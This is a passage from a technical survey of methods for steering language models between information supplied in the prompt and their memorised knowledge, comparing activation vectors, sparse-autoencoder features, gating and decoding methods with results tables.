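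ContextFocus gained 7.4 points here, compared with 19.9 in its own paper, using the same test set and a model from the same release. Scoring may account for much of the difference, since Lou and colleagues give no credit for replies that name both answers.

Steering also has less effect when the evidence in the prompt is strong. At the highest of four levels of contextual evidence, Llama gave the context answer 73.5% of the time without steering and 74.8% with it.

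### Vectors made from harmless passages

The vector might have little to do with conflict between the passage and the model's memory, because adding any passage to a bare question also changes the prompt's length and format and gives the model something to read. Lou and colleagues therefore built two more vectors, one using passages that agree with the model's memory and one using passages about something else. The table shows how each vector changed Llama's answers.

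| Test set and target | No steering | False passages | Agreeing passages | Irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict, memory | 15.9% | 86.5% | 72.6% | 74.0% |
| MacNoise, memory | 46.2% | 73.5% | 67.1% | 62.1% |
| MemoTrap, memory | 67.1% | 84.1% | 71.7% | 75.3% |
| CounterFact, memory | 36.0% | 54.4% | 46.1% | 49.1% |
| ParaConflict, context | 81.7% | 96.5% | 84.4% | 83.2% |
| MacNoise, context | 27.4% | 44.5% | 31.2% | 34.0% |
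| MemoTrap, context | 29.7% | 57.0% | 49.9% | 47.5% |
| CounterFact, context | 60.8% | 64.1% | 57.6% | 55.1% |

The vector from false passages did best in every row, so conflict contributes something, but how much varies a lot. When steering toward memory on ParaConflict, the vector from irrelevant passages, which create no conflict, achieved 82% of the full gain. When steering toward the context, the controls were much weaker on most datasets, but on MemoTrap they achieved 65% to 74% of the gain.

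The three vectors have cosine similarities of 0.87 to 0.90 with one another. Some similarity is unavoidable because all three use the same average for bare questions, but values this high mean that adding any passage moves the activation in much the same direction. Similar vectors can still have different effects. Across 67 behaviors and three models, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that the similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in how steering one behavior affected another.

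### Transfer to other test sets

Lou and colleagues then took the vector from NQ-Swap and applied it to the other conflict sets without recomputing it. In Llama, the effects ranged from very large to almost nothing:

| Test set | Memory answers, before and after | Context answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 15.8% → 83.9% | 81.4% → 90.8% |
| MacNoise | 46.2% → 60.0% | 27.0% → 34.1% |
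| MemoTrap | 66.7% → 75.4% | 30.0% → 53.3% |
| CounterFact | 35.7% → 38.9% | 60.0% → 60.7% |

The datasets on which the vector has little effect differ between models. On CounterFact, Llama gained only 0.7 points toward the context, while Gemma gained 25.2. On MemoTrap, Llama gained 23.3 points and Gemma 3.9. This makes it hard to predict where the vector will work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering is less reliable when the activation differences for individual prompt pairs point in inconsistent directions, or when the two groups of activations overlap along the vector. Checking for both on CounterFact might explain why Llama barely responds there.

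The paper's most ambitious test uses tasks that are not built around a choice between two answers. RGB and CRAG provide retrieved documents; LoCoMo, LoCoMo-Plus and LongMemEval provide long conversation histories; and IFEval and FollowBench give detailed instructions for the form of the reply. The scores are again for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Task | No steering | Vector from a random split | Lou and colleagues' direction |
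|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | 62.0 | 64.0 | 82.0 |
| CRAG | 23.7 | 24.7 | 25.8 |
| LoCoMo | 8.5 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| LoCoMo-Plus | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.7 |
| LongMemEval | 43.2 | 42.8 | 45.4 |
| IFEval | 33.6 | 33.9 | 35.0 |
| FollowBench | 14.5 | 12.9 | 14.9 |

RGB stands out, but the version used here is another conflict test. Its 100 questions come with passages that support a false answer, and the model scores by giving that answer. CRAG is closer to ordinary search, with web snippets that may be stale, noisy or only partly relevant. The gain on CRAG was 2.1 points, and a random vector produced about half of that. The other models also improved on every task, usually by a few points. The largest exception was Qwen3-8B, which rose from 28.2 to 45.4 on LoCoMo-Plus.

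### What steering costs

A deployed system would normally have no information about whether a passage conflicts with the model's memory, so the vectors' effect on ordinary questions matters as much as the gain. Lou and colleagues also applied the same vectors without a conflicting passage in the prompt, using questions that Llama had answered correctly.

| Test set | No steering | Steering toward memory | Steering toward the context |
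|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 100% | 98.0% | 85.5% |
| MacNoise | 100% | 80.8% | 86.7% |
| MemoTrap | 100% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| CounterFact | 100% | 88.8% | 91.7% |

Pushing the model toward the context lowered its score by 8 to 15 points. Pushing it toward memory lowered the score even more on three of the four sets, although this should have made correct recall easier, if anything. Some of the loss must therefore come from the steering disrupting the model, rather than from the model looking for a passage that isn't there.

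Stronger steering also produced fewer valid outputs. This makes some gains look bigger than they are, because the test of different strengths reports rates as percentages of valid outputs. On MemoTrap, steering toward memory raised the rate of memory answers from 67.0% of 624 valid outputs to 85.6% of 465, but the number of memory answers fell from about 418 to 398. On CounterFact, the number of context answers also fell slightly, even though their rate rose. The strengths chosen in this test for steering toward memory ranged from 1.6 to 3.0, depending on the test set, which seems inconsistent with the paper's statement that they were selected on NQ-Swap alone.

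A passage that is related but doesn't answer the question causes more trouble than no passage. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) made their own mean-difference vector for context reliance and tested it on 500 questions of each kind. One question was who won the 1994 college basketball championship, and its distracting passage named the 1996 winner. In the table, the first pair of columns gives the share of exact matches with the updated answer, and the other columns give the share with the original answer.

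| Model | Updated passage, before | After | No passage, before | After | Distracting passage, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, steering lost 21 points on distracting passages and gained 17 on updated ones. The vector had been built partly from examples meant to preserve memorized answers, but it preserved them only when there was no passage, not when the passage was misleading. Retrieval systems often return passages that are related to the question but don't answer it, so this may be the most important drawback in practice. *TASK Memory* (Zhao, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trade-off with an assistant's stored notes.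 The study used a combined score for using notes when they apply and ignoring them otherwise, and pushing the model toward a note regardless of the question lowered that score from 0.811 to 0.780.

### A general preference or something narrower

Lou and colleagues conclude that their direction captures "a transferable preference for external knowledge" that different kinds of task share. The best evidence is that a vector made from short factual conflicts helped at all with conversation histories and formatting rules. In Shih and colleagues' experiments, directions for how authoritative a claim sounds transferred much less well, even between questions about colors and questions about materials.

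This conclusion is in some tension with the control experiment. Lou and colleagues argue that the direction reflects competition between sources because the results for agreeing and irrelevant passages were weaker. But no memorized fact competes with an instruction to write four bullet points. If the direction helps there because it represents a general preference for supplied information, a vector made from agreeing passages should work about as well. Testing the control vectors on LoCoMo and IFEval would show which explanation is more accurate.

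A narrower reading is that the vector makes the model more likely to copy a candidate answer that is easy to find in the prompt. This fits how Lou and colleagues select their questions, since in every run on one side of the subtraction the model is about to repeat a word from the passage. It would also explain why RGB improves by 20 points and CRAG by 2, because the hard part of CRAG is often deciding which snippet to believe or working out a date. The reading also fits Goyal and Daumé's results with distracting passages, since relying more on evidence in general shouldn't make a model more likely to answer a question about 1994 with the 1996 winner. The main evidence against this reading is the improvement in following instructions, but Llama's gains are about as small as the reported margins of error. Mistral's rise on IFEval, from 25.1 to 29.4, is harder to dismiss.

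Changes in style could account for another part of the increase. If the model already gives the text's answer first and then objects ("although the correct answer is 23"), steering that only removes the objection still raises the context-following rate. Scoring the first answer in each reply separately from any later correction would show how much of the increase comes from this.

A more basic problem is that the worked examples from the complex tasks appear to contradict the paper's definition of steering strength, in which positive values push the model toward memory. In these examples, Llama switches from the true winner of a tennis final to the false one in the supplied passage, even though all the listed strengths are positive. The sign convention was probably reversed for these tasks. If it wasn't, steering in the same direction favors memory on one test and the text on another, so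 the direction can't represent a simple preference for either.

Steering can also succeed through changes far larger than those the model makes on its own. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) examined two averaged vectors that made models change a verb's tense or translate a word. The vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change in the activation, and edits of natural size had very little effect. The strengths selected for Llama in Lou and colleagues' tests were only one to three times the average difference between their prompts, much closer to what happens in normal operation. Testing the vector at a strength of exactly one, in both directions and on every test set, would still be useful.

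## Sparse autoencoder features that select the source

A steering vector made by subtracting the average activations for two sets of prompts contains everything that differs between the sets, including length and format. A sparse autoencoder can break an activation into parts, which might let researchers edit only the parts that affect the choice between text and memory.

### From one dense vector to many features

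A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train separately on a model's activations, usually one for each layer. Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list of numbers, z, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from that list:

z = σ(W(h − b) + b′)

ĥ = b + Σᵢ zᵢ fᵢ

W, b and b′ are learned, and σ sets negative or very small values to zero. Each fᵢ is a learned vector called a feature, and zᵢ is its activity. Training minimizes the reconstruction error, ‖h − ĥ‖², plus a penalty on the number of active features, so a few of the many features have to describe each activation. Llama-3-8B's activations have 4,096 coordinates, and the autoencoders in the experiments below have 131,072 features for each of its layers.

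A single coordinate of h usually contributes to many unrelated properties, so changing it affects all of them. Sparse autoencoder features are intended to have one meaning each. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, compared 100 random features with 100 random feed-forward neurons. The features were easier to interpret on average, and the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

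If one feature encoded "answer from the passage" and others encoded the topic, an edit could change the first without changing the others. The edit would still be a dense vector, because a sum of features is dense. Any advantage has to come from choosing better features or from adjusting the edit to each prompt.

### How SpARE selects features

Zhao and colleagues tried this with SpARE, using prompts whose passage contradicts the memorized answer. Each prompt began with three worked examples in which passage and memory agreed, so they didn't indicate which source to prefer. They sorted the prompts by whether the model gave the context answer or the memory answer, and encoded the model's activation at the last token. Because both groups contain a conflict, the contrast is cleaner than ContextFocus's, where one side has no passage, but the two groups contain different questions.

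They then scored each feature by the mutual information between its activity Z and the model's choice Y:

I(Z; Y) = Σ P(z, y) log [P(z, y) / (P(z) P(y))]

The score is zero if the feature's activity is unrelated to the choice. With two groups of equal size and logarithms to base 2, a feature that is active on every context prompt and no memory prompt scores 1. A feature that is active on 80% of context prompts and 20% of memory prompts scores about 0.28.

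In each layer, they kept the highest-scoring features until the scores added up to a set share of the layer's total, 1% in Gemma-2-9B and 7% in Llama-3-8B. For Gemma, this selected 55 to 107 features per layer, for a total of about 400 of the 786,000 features in the six layers they edited. The selected features that were more active on context prompts became the context group, and the rest became the memory group.

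### Removing one group and adding the other

To steer toward memory, SpARE removes context features and adds memory features. Let cᵢ be a context feature's average activity on prompts that the model answered from the text, and let mᵢ be a memory feature's average on prompts that it answered from memory. The amounts to remove and add are

rᵢ = min(zᵢ, cᵢ)  aᵢ = max(mᵢ − zᵢ, 0)

and the edited activation is

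h′ = h + α(Σ aᵢfᵢ − Σ rᵢfᵢ)

Suppose a context feature averages 4 and is now at 3, so r is 3. A memory feature averages 5 and is at 2, so a is 3. If the memory feature were already at 6, the edit would add nothing. These limits are meant to prevent unnecessary changes, but Zhao and colleagues chose strengths α from 1.8 to 3. At α = 2, the edit subtracts 6 from the context feature, which is only at 3.

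To steer toward the text, SpARE swaps the two groups. The edit applies only to the last token of the prompt, in layers 12 to 15 of Llama-2-7B, 13 to 16 of Llama-3-8B, and 23 to 25 and 29 to 31 of Gemma-2-9B. In single-layer edits, the middle layers worked best, and probes also detect conflict most accurately there. SpARE adds its changes to the original activation h because replacing h with the decoder's imperfect reconstruction reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

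The edit had to both remove and add features. When it only removed them, the models gave neither answer, and when it only added them, the models did worse than with no steering. A version that made the same change for every prompt had almost no effect.

### Results on NQ-Swap and MacNoise

The table shows exact-match rates on NQ-Swap. Activation addition uses a dense vector made by subtracting averages. The "worked examples" are demonstrations in which the sources conflict and the answer follows the desired one.

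| Method | Llama-3-8B, toward memory | Gemma-2-9B, toward memory | Llama-3-8B, toward context | Gemma-2-9B, toward context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.6% | 26.3% | 42.7% | 46.0% |
| Activation addition | 37.9% | 27.7% | 51.9% | 46.9% |
| Context-aware decoding | 33.7% | 41.2% | 65.7% | 63.1% |
| Worked examples | 43.7% | 43.1% | 73.4% | 70.2% |
| SpARE | 47.5% | 44.1% | 77.7% | 73.8% |

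Zhao and colleagues report that SpARE outperforms other activation methods by about 10 points overall and contrastive decoding, the family that includes context-aware decoding, by about 15. Averaged across all three models and both datasets, SpARE beats context-aware decoding by about 15 points when steering models toward the context, but by only about 6 when steering them toward memory.

Worked examples came close to SpARE on NQ-Swap and need no access to the model's internals. On MacNoise, however, they lowered Llama-3-8B's rate of context answers from 69.4% to 51.8%, while SpARE raised it to 92.2%.

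SpARE needs no further training once a model has sparse autoencoders. No public ones were available for Llama-2-7B, and training them took about 300 hours per layer on an A100 GPU, compared with minutes for the ContextFocus vector.

### The dispute over steering with features

The strongest criticism of feature-based steering comes from tests of a different task. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether steering could make Gemma-2 models mention a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while following an unrelated instruction. The 500 concepts came from feature descriptions on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogs sparse autoencoder features. Another language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency, and the overall score was their harmonic mean. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero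 makes the score zero.

Averaged over two models and two layers in each, prompting scored 0.894 for steering, a difference of averages scored 0.239, and sparse autoencoder features scored 0.165. Choosing features with labeled examples raised their AUROC for detecting concepts from 0.695 to 0.917, but their steering score fell slightly, to 0.157. Wu and colleagues attribute the weak results partly to poor feature descriptions.

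Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, reply that a feature can respond to a word without making the model write it. One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2 responds to "primary", and strengthening it eventually makes the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 makes the model write about hair. To find features of the second kind, they list the 20 tokens that a feature's vector favors most, strengthen the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and compute

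S = P(steered) − P(unsteered), with P = (1 − r/V) p

Here r and p are the rank and probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, and V is the vocabulary size. The hair feature scores 0.81 and the "primary" feature scores almost zero. The table shows how this filter affects Gemma-2-9B's *AxBench* scores.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
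| Difference of averages | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Features, as tested in *AxBench* | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Features, retested without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features with S of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, which is roughly how their scores compare with the original *AxBench* scores. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the scores rose by factors of 1.9 and 1.2. The filter probably also makes the test easier, because each concept comes from one feature, and removing the feature removes the concept from the test.

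In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) changed the feature descriptions instead, matching features to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". With these labels, steering performed almost as well as LoRA but still worse than prompting. Adding Arad and colleagues' output score helped only modestly, so the better labels may have mattered more.

None of these three papers tested the choice between context and memory. The output score would be hard to use for studying that choice because it is based on a fixed list of words that each feature promotes, and a feature that favors the text has to promote "London" on one prompt and "775" on the next. Researchers can still follow the broader advice to choose features by their effect, by strengthening each feature and counting how many answers change.

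### Direct tests on knowledge conflicts

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) tested steering on NQ-Swap, among other tasks. On Llama-2-7B, features selected by SpARE's rule gave a success rate of 69.7%, compared with 63.6% for a dense vector. On Gemma-2-2B, the dense vector was slightly ahead, at 60.3% to 59.8%. Three other ways of ranking features came within about 1.5 points of SpARE's on both models. All the methods, as Liu and colleagues describe them, add a fixed vector in one layer, so the comparison seems to leave out SpARE's adjustment to each prompt. Steering still worked well on both models, although Zhao and colleagues had found a fixed edit nearly useless.

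Their own method accounts for the fact that autoencoders often split one concept into several similar features, some of which rank low. After choosing a high-ranked feature, they add its nearest neighbors, measured by the cosine between feature vectors, and give less weight to the less similar ones, keeping the total number of features the same. On NQ-Swap, this raised success rates by 0.1 to 1.8 points on the two models, but repeated runs of the same method typically varied by one to three points. The gains were larger on some other tasks, such as making text less toxic, so neighbors may matter less for selecting a source.

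*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that SpARE uses too many features. In layers 30 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, some single features changed more answers than SpARE's whole set for the layer. The paper's method strengthens the top ten features of each layer one at a time and records which later features rise most. It then finds features that many others activate, tests these individually on 200 questions, and keeps 8 to 15 in total. For NQ-Swap, it kept eleven features in Gemma. Six are in layers 23 to 25, and all six are also on SpARE's list. The other five are in layers 26 and 28, which SpARE doesn't edit.

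The next table compares the two methods, both set up on NQ-Swap. The conflict prompts are those the models originally answered from memory. FaithEval consists of passages written from scratch to support a false answer.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, no steering | SpARE | Key paths | Gemma-2-9B, no steering | SpARE | Key paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap, conflict | 0.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 | 0.7 | 69.5 | 79.3 |
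| NQ-Swap, no conflict | 99.0 | 84.5 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 76.8 | 99.2 |
| FaithEval | 48.0 | 13.1 | 60.9 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 60.5 |
| GSM8K (math) | 40.9 | 36.7 | 38.8 | 62.6 | 55.4 | 61.6 |

Zhang and colleagues report that key paths improve on SpARE by an average of 18% in relative terms, or about 10 points across three models and two datasets. More than half of that difference comes from Gemma on MacNoise, where SpARE scored 43.0 and key paths 75.8. Key paths have a clearer advantage in side effects, because SpARE made both models worse at using passages that agreed with their memory. On FaithEval, SpARE made Llama-3.1-8B follow the text far less than without steering, so features chosen on swapped names can fail on fluent passages. SpARE still did much better than context-aware decoding, which scored only 14.7 and 11.5 on the conflict prompts.

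Zhang and colleagues also obtained these results by only adding features, which had failed for Zhao and colleagues. The choice of features and strengths may therefore matter more than the removal step. In Lou and colleagues' comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, SpARE had the highest rate of answers from memory, but several methods were better at steering the model toward the context.

### What the selected features do

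Zhao and colleagues listed the features they selected in Gemma by number but didn't interpret them. Features chosen by similar statistics often have descriptions unrelated to the task. Of the top five features that Liu and colleagues found for reducing toxicity, two concerned anger and vulgar language, and another concerned medical test results. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) describes the same problem with 140 features that separated good summaries from bad ones. Neuronpedia had explanations for 113 of them, most of which were about things like numbers and code.

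A feature can affect behavior without having a clear description. In *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025), a model had to name the color of a word that spelled a different color. One group of features was more active after a conflict, but they were active in so many contexts that they had no clear meaning. Removing the group raised the error rate from 2.5% to 20.8% when the previous trial had also involved a conflict, and from 17.5% to 59.2% when it hadn't.

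Zhang and colleagues measured how source-selection features affect attention. Strengthening a key feature in layer 28 of Gemma made most heads in the next key layer attend more to the context answer. A feature with high mutual information but little effect on the answers increased this attention less and reduced it more often. Some features in layer 24 reduced attention to the answer in the following layer but increased it in later layers, apparently by activating later features. This suggests that the features promote the context answer partly by directing attention to it, which would help the heads that copy it.

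However, these single-feature tests used twice the largest recorded activation for each feature, so they don't show how much Gemma relies on the features at ordinary levels. SpARE's removal-only test doesn't show this either, because it left the models unable to give either answer. A better test would set only the key features to zero on prompts where Gemma already follows the text.

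## How dependable grounding becomes under these interventions

Most of the interventions so far push answers in a direction chosen beforehand. This can raise the context-following rate a lot, but people who rely on a model to answer from documents need it to follow sound passages and keep its memorized answer when a passage is false or irrelevant. They also need it to do its other work as well as before, and they need a measurement of how often it fails on the kind of documents it will receive.

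### Why a fixed push isn't enough

Suppose one passage correctly states that Argentina has won three World Cups, while the model has memorized two. Another falsely states that the capital of France is London. Let g be the logit of the context answer minus the logit of the memorized answer, and suppose g is −1 in both cases. An intervention that adds 2 to g makes the model follow the text both times, which corrects the first answer but makes the second wrong. If g were −1 for the World Cup passage and −3 for the London one, the same intervention would get both right. Adding a fixed amount therefore works only if g is already higher when the text is true.

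These interventions don't guarantee dependable grounding. Gemma-2b, for example, almost never kept its memorized answer after reading a fluent false passage. JuICE restored most of those answers, but only because the experimenters knew the passages were false and steered the model toward its memory.

How much steering by a fixed amount helps also depends on what the search tool returns. In Llama-3.1-8B, Goyal and Daumé measured a 17-point gain on updated passages and a 21-point loss on distracting ones. For a system that received just these two kinds, steering would help overall only if more than 55% of the passages were updates. Four newer methods are designed to avoid this trade-off by intervening only in some cases.

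### SPARK: gates on the feed-forward layers

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, leave the model's weights unchanged and add a small gate to each feed-forward layer. Some of the same researchers developed ParamMute, which switches a fixed set of these layers off. SPARK, which first appeared in June 2026 under the name SHIFT, instead multiplies each layer's output by a factor that depends on the current activation h:

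αˡ = 2σ(wˡ · h + bˡ)

The factor can range from 0 to 2 and starts at 1, which leaves the layer's contribution unchanged. If training makes wˡ · h + bˡ equal to −1 on some prompt, the factor is about 0.54 and the layer contributes roughly half as much as usual.

Reinforcement learning trains the gates. The model writes four replies to each prompt, and each reply can earn one reward for the right format and another for the right answer. About half of the training prompts pair a question that the model gets wrong from memory with a passage that supports the right answer. The rest pair a question that the model gets right from memory with an unhelpful passage, and the memorized answer earns the reward for accuracy.

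The table shows the word overlap (F1) between Qwen3-8B's answers and the correct answers, averaged over six question sets. Knowledgeable-R1 is a fine-tuning method with a similar goal.

| Memory | Passage | Unmodified | Knowledgeable-R1 | SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 84.8 | 85.2 | 85.5 |
| Right | Wrong | 40.5 | 41.3 | 52.0 |
| Wrong | Right | 66.1 | 66.0 | 66.1 |

SPARK gained 11.5 points on wrong passages and lost nothing on right ones. No fixed push in the earlier experiments had this result. But with a score of 52, the model still misses many questions it could have answered without the passage. The "wrong" passages are search results that resemble the question but don't contain the model's answer, so the test measures resistance to distraction more than resistance to direct falsehoods.

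The gates' values separated the two kinds of conflict with an AUROC of only 0.707, so they often fail to identify the right source. On ordinary passages, SPARK raised Qwen3-8B's average only from 75.1 to 75.9. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B's average rose from 56.0 to 67.0, but much of that gain has little to do with choosing a source. On three of the datasets, SPARK raised its average from 59.9 to 69.1, while training on the format reward alone raised it to 65.2.

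### TASK Memory: a choice for each note and question

*TASK Memory* concerns assistants that store notes about changed facts. The model may ignore a note or apply it to the wrong subject. For example, if a note says that one athlete has changed sports, the model may give the new sport when the user asks about a different athlete. Zhao and colleagues test whether each question is about the note and steer the model based on the result.

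The test uses activations inside an early feed-forward layer. From each note's subject, they compute a direction û, scaled so that the note's own subject scores 1. A question's score is its best match over all token positions t:

r = maxₜ (û · kₜ)

where kₜ is the layer's internal activation at position t. The threshold lies halfway between the lowest score on prompts about the note and the highest score on similar questions about other subjects. If those scores are 0.8 and 0.4, the threshold is 0.6. Above the threshold, the method adds a vector trained to make the model use the note. Below it, the method adds a second vector, trained to reproduce what the model would answer without the note.

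The next table gives results for Qwen3-8B on CounterFact with the note always in the prompt. The last column covers only questions about other subjects that the model answered correctly without the note.

| Method | Uses the note when asked about it | Gives the note's answer for other subjects | Keeps correct answers about other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note only | 88.2% | 39.2% | 67.8% |
| Note and fixed vector | 88.2% | 43.5% | 60.9% |
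| Note and chosen vector | 96.7% | 7.5% | 81.7% |

With text notes alone, five models with 8 to 27 billion parameters still gave the outdated answer on 4.9% to 46.3% of the questions where they had memorized it. The method lowered this to at most 1.5%. Zhao and colleagues registered the main comparisons in advance and ran each test set once, which makes these results more trustworthy than most.

Changing what the model can read sometimes helps more than steering it. When the assistant had to search 300 notes, just hiding the notes that failed the test raised the combined score on CounterFact from 0.782 to 0.898. Adding the steering vectors raised it to 0.950, so hiding notes accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain.

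The method works less well when relevance is harder to define. On questions that need several facts, where the note concerns one that the question doesn't mention, the second vector suppressed notes that the model needed, and accuracy fell from 69.0% to 62.2%. On long conversations, the vectors raised accuracy only from 32.8% to 34.2%, while the same model reached 60.3% with the whole conversation in its prompt.

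A more basic limit is that the test measures a note's relevance but not its truth. Zhao and colleagues warn that the method also makes models adopt wrong notes more reliably, so the system needs a separate check for accuracy before it stores a note.

### CK-PLUG: confidence at each token

Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs. Context*, use the model's confidence as a sign of conflict. Their method, CK-PLUG, changes output probabilities rather than activations. For each token, it computes the entropy H, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, with and without the text:

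CG = H(without text) − H(with text)

If the text makes the model less certain, this "confidence gain" is negative and the method treats the token as a conflict. It then scores each candidate y by

α log p(y | question) + (1 − α) log [p(y | text, question) / p(y | question)]

The first term favors memory, and the second favors whatever the text made more likely. A user can set α by hand. On passages with swapped answers, different settings moved Llama-3-8B's share of memory answers from 43.5% to anywhere between 9.9% and 71.9%, counting only replies that matched either source. Conflict detection kept the replies usable. At α = 0, 82.4% of replies contained one of the two expected answers, compared with 53.8% when the method changed every token.

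A manual setting is still a fixed preference. In the automatic mode, α is the entropy with the text divided by the sum of the entropies with and without it. With the threshold at zero, the method acts only when the entropy with the text is larger, so α is above one half in those cases. At one half, the formula leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged, and above that it adds weight to memory, so the automatic mode can push only toward memory.

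In the Argentina example, with made-up probabilities, the model gives "two" 90% and "three" 10% without the text, an entropy of 0.47 bits. With the text, it correctly favors "three" by 60% to 40%, an entropy of 0.97 bits. The confidence gain is −0.50 and α is 0.67, so the formula makes "two" the top answer again, at about 65%. If a persuasive false passage leads the model to give London 95%, the entropy is 0.29 bits. If the model gave Paris 90% without that passage, the gain is positive and the method does nothing.

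Such cases can't have been very common in tests with accurate search results. The automatic mode improved 20 of 24 combinations of model and task, usually by less than two points. In SPARK's comparison, however, CK-PLUG raised Qwen3-1.7B's average from 56.0 to 63.1 but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 75.1 to 69.5.

### ProbeRAG: training attention toward conflicts

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* builds a method called ProbeRAG on its conflict probe. GPT-4o first splits the retrieved text into single statements, and the system keeps those most similar to the question. The probe then reads the model's activations for each statement, and the system puts markers around those that seem to contradict the model's memory. Finally, fine-tuning minimizes

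(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × average of (1 − Aᵢⱼ)

where Aᵢⱼ is the attention from a later token i to a token j in a marked statement. The second part rewards attention to exactly the statements that the model would otherwise tend to reject.

ProbeRAG therefore selects which claims to mark, but marking a claim always makes the model rely more on the text. If a passage says that the capital of France is London, the system marks the claim and the trained model attends to it more. With Llama-3.1-8B, ProbeRAG reached 91.7% exact matches on ConFiQA questions that need one fact. ConFiQA's passages are deliberately false, so the model gave a false answer to about nine in ten of these questions. This behavior suits someone who wants to know what a document claims, but not someone who wants a true answer.

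### Compared with prompting and fine-tuning

The ProbeRAG experiments also compare other ways to make a model follow the text it is given. The table gives exact-match scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The opinion prompt resembles the "Bob" prompt from the ContextFocus tests, and CANOE is another training method. SQuAD is the only one of these tests with ordinary passages.

| Method | ConFiQA, one fact | ConFiQA, several false facts | FaithEval | SQuAD |
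|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage only | 49.0 | 22.5 | 53.1 | 46.0 |
| Opinion prompt | 67.4 | 57.3 | 15.1 | 47.7 |
| Context-aware decoding | 38.1 | 11.4 | 42.7 | 41.8 |
| ContextDPO (training) | 76.7 | 67.7 | 53.7 | 45.8 |
| CANOE (training) | 77.7 | 74.2 | 56.3 | 49.7 |
| ParamMute (muting and training) | 73.2 | 60.9 | 56.2 | 48.5 |
| ProbeRAG | 91.7 | 87.7 | 64.4 | 53.3 |

A better prompt produced a large share of the gain on ConFiQA and required almost no extra resources, but it failed badly on FaithEval. The training methods were more consistent. ProbeRAG's use of internal signals can't explain all of its lead, because it also filters the passages and trains the model. On Qwen3-8B, the decoding method AdaCAD beat ProbeRAG on SQuAD by 67.4 to 55.7.

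Prompting also does well in other studies. Rewording the prompt worked better than ContextFocus in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. In the *TASK Memory* tests, worked examples in the prompt beat the chosen vectors by 9.7 points in Gemma-3-27B on zsRE, a set of simple factual questions. In three of the other four models, neither method was significantly better. On CounterFact, where the examples led models to apply notes to the wrong subjects, the vectors did better by 2.7 to 39.4 points.

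Leaving the weights alone mainly helps the model keep its other abilities. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-1.7B's MMLU score by 5.1 points, while SPARK lowered it by 1.2. For Qwen3-8B, SPARK lowered the score by only 0.1 points. Fine-tuning also transferred poorly in those experiments, lowering Qwen3-8B's score on one-fact ConFiQA questions from 27.2% to 12.6%, while SPARK raised it slightly, to 28.6%.

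Before any intervention, Qwen3-8B's exact-match score on these questions was 27.2% in SPARK's tests and 64.2% in ProbeRAG's, so the prompts or the scoring must have differed a lot. A developer therefore couldn't rely on either paper to learn how often Qwen3-8B departs from the text it is given.

### How the task changes which source wins

Larger models also respond strongly to the setting of a question. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five of them through their public interfaces on questions such as who directed a film. Each model saw one false sentence. In the second condition, the model had first given its own answer, and the user then presented the false sentence in a later turn as a new source that disagreed. The last two conditions used 100 of these questions and an explicit instruction. The figures for those two conditions appear to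 leave out replies that gave neither answer.

| Model | False sentence alone | After its own answer | "Based ONLY on the document" | "Use your own knowledge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |

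DeepSeek V3 and GPT-5.5 follow the context at almost the same rate in the first condition but differ by 31 percentage points in the second, so a test that used only the first would miss the difference. How well known the fact was also mattered, mainly after a model had committed to an answer. GPT-5.5 then switched to the false answer on 94.6% of obscure questions and 71.0% of famous ones.

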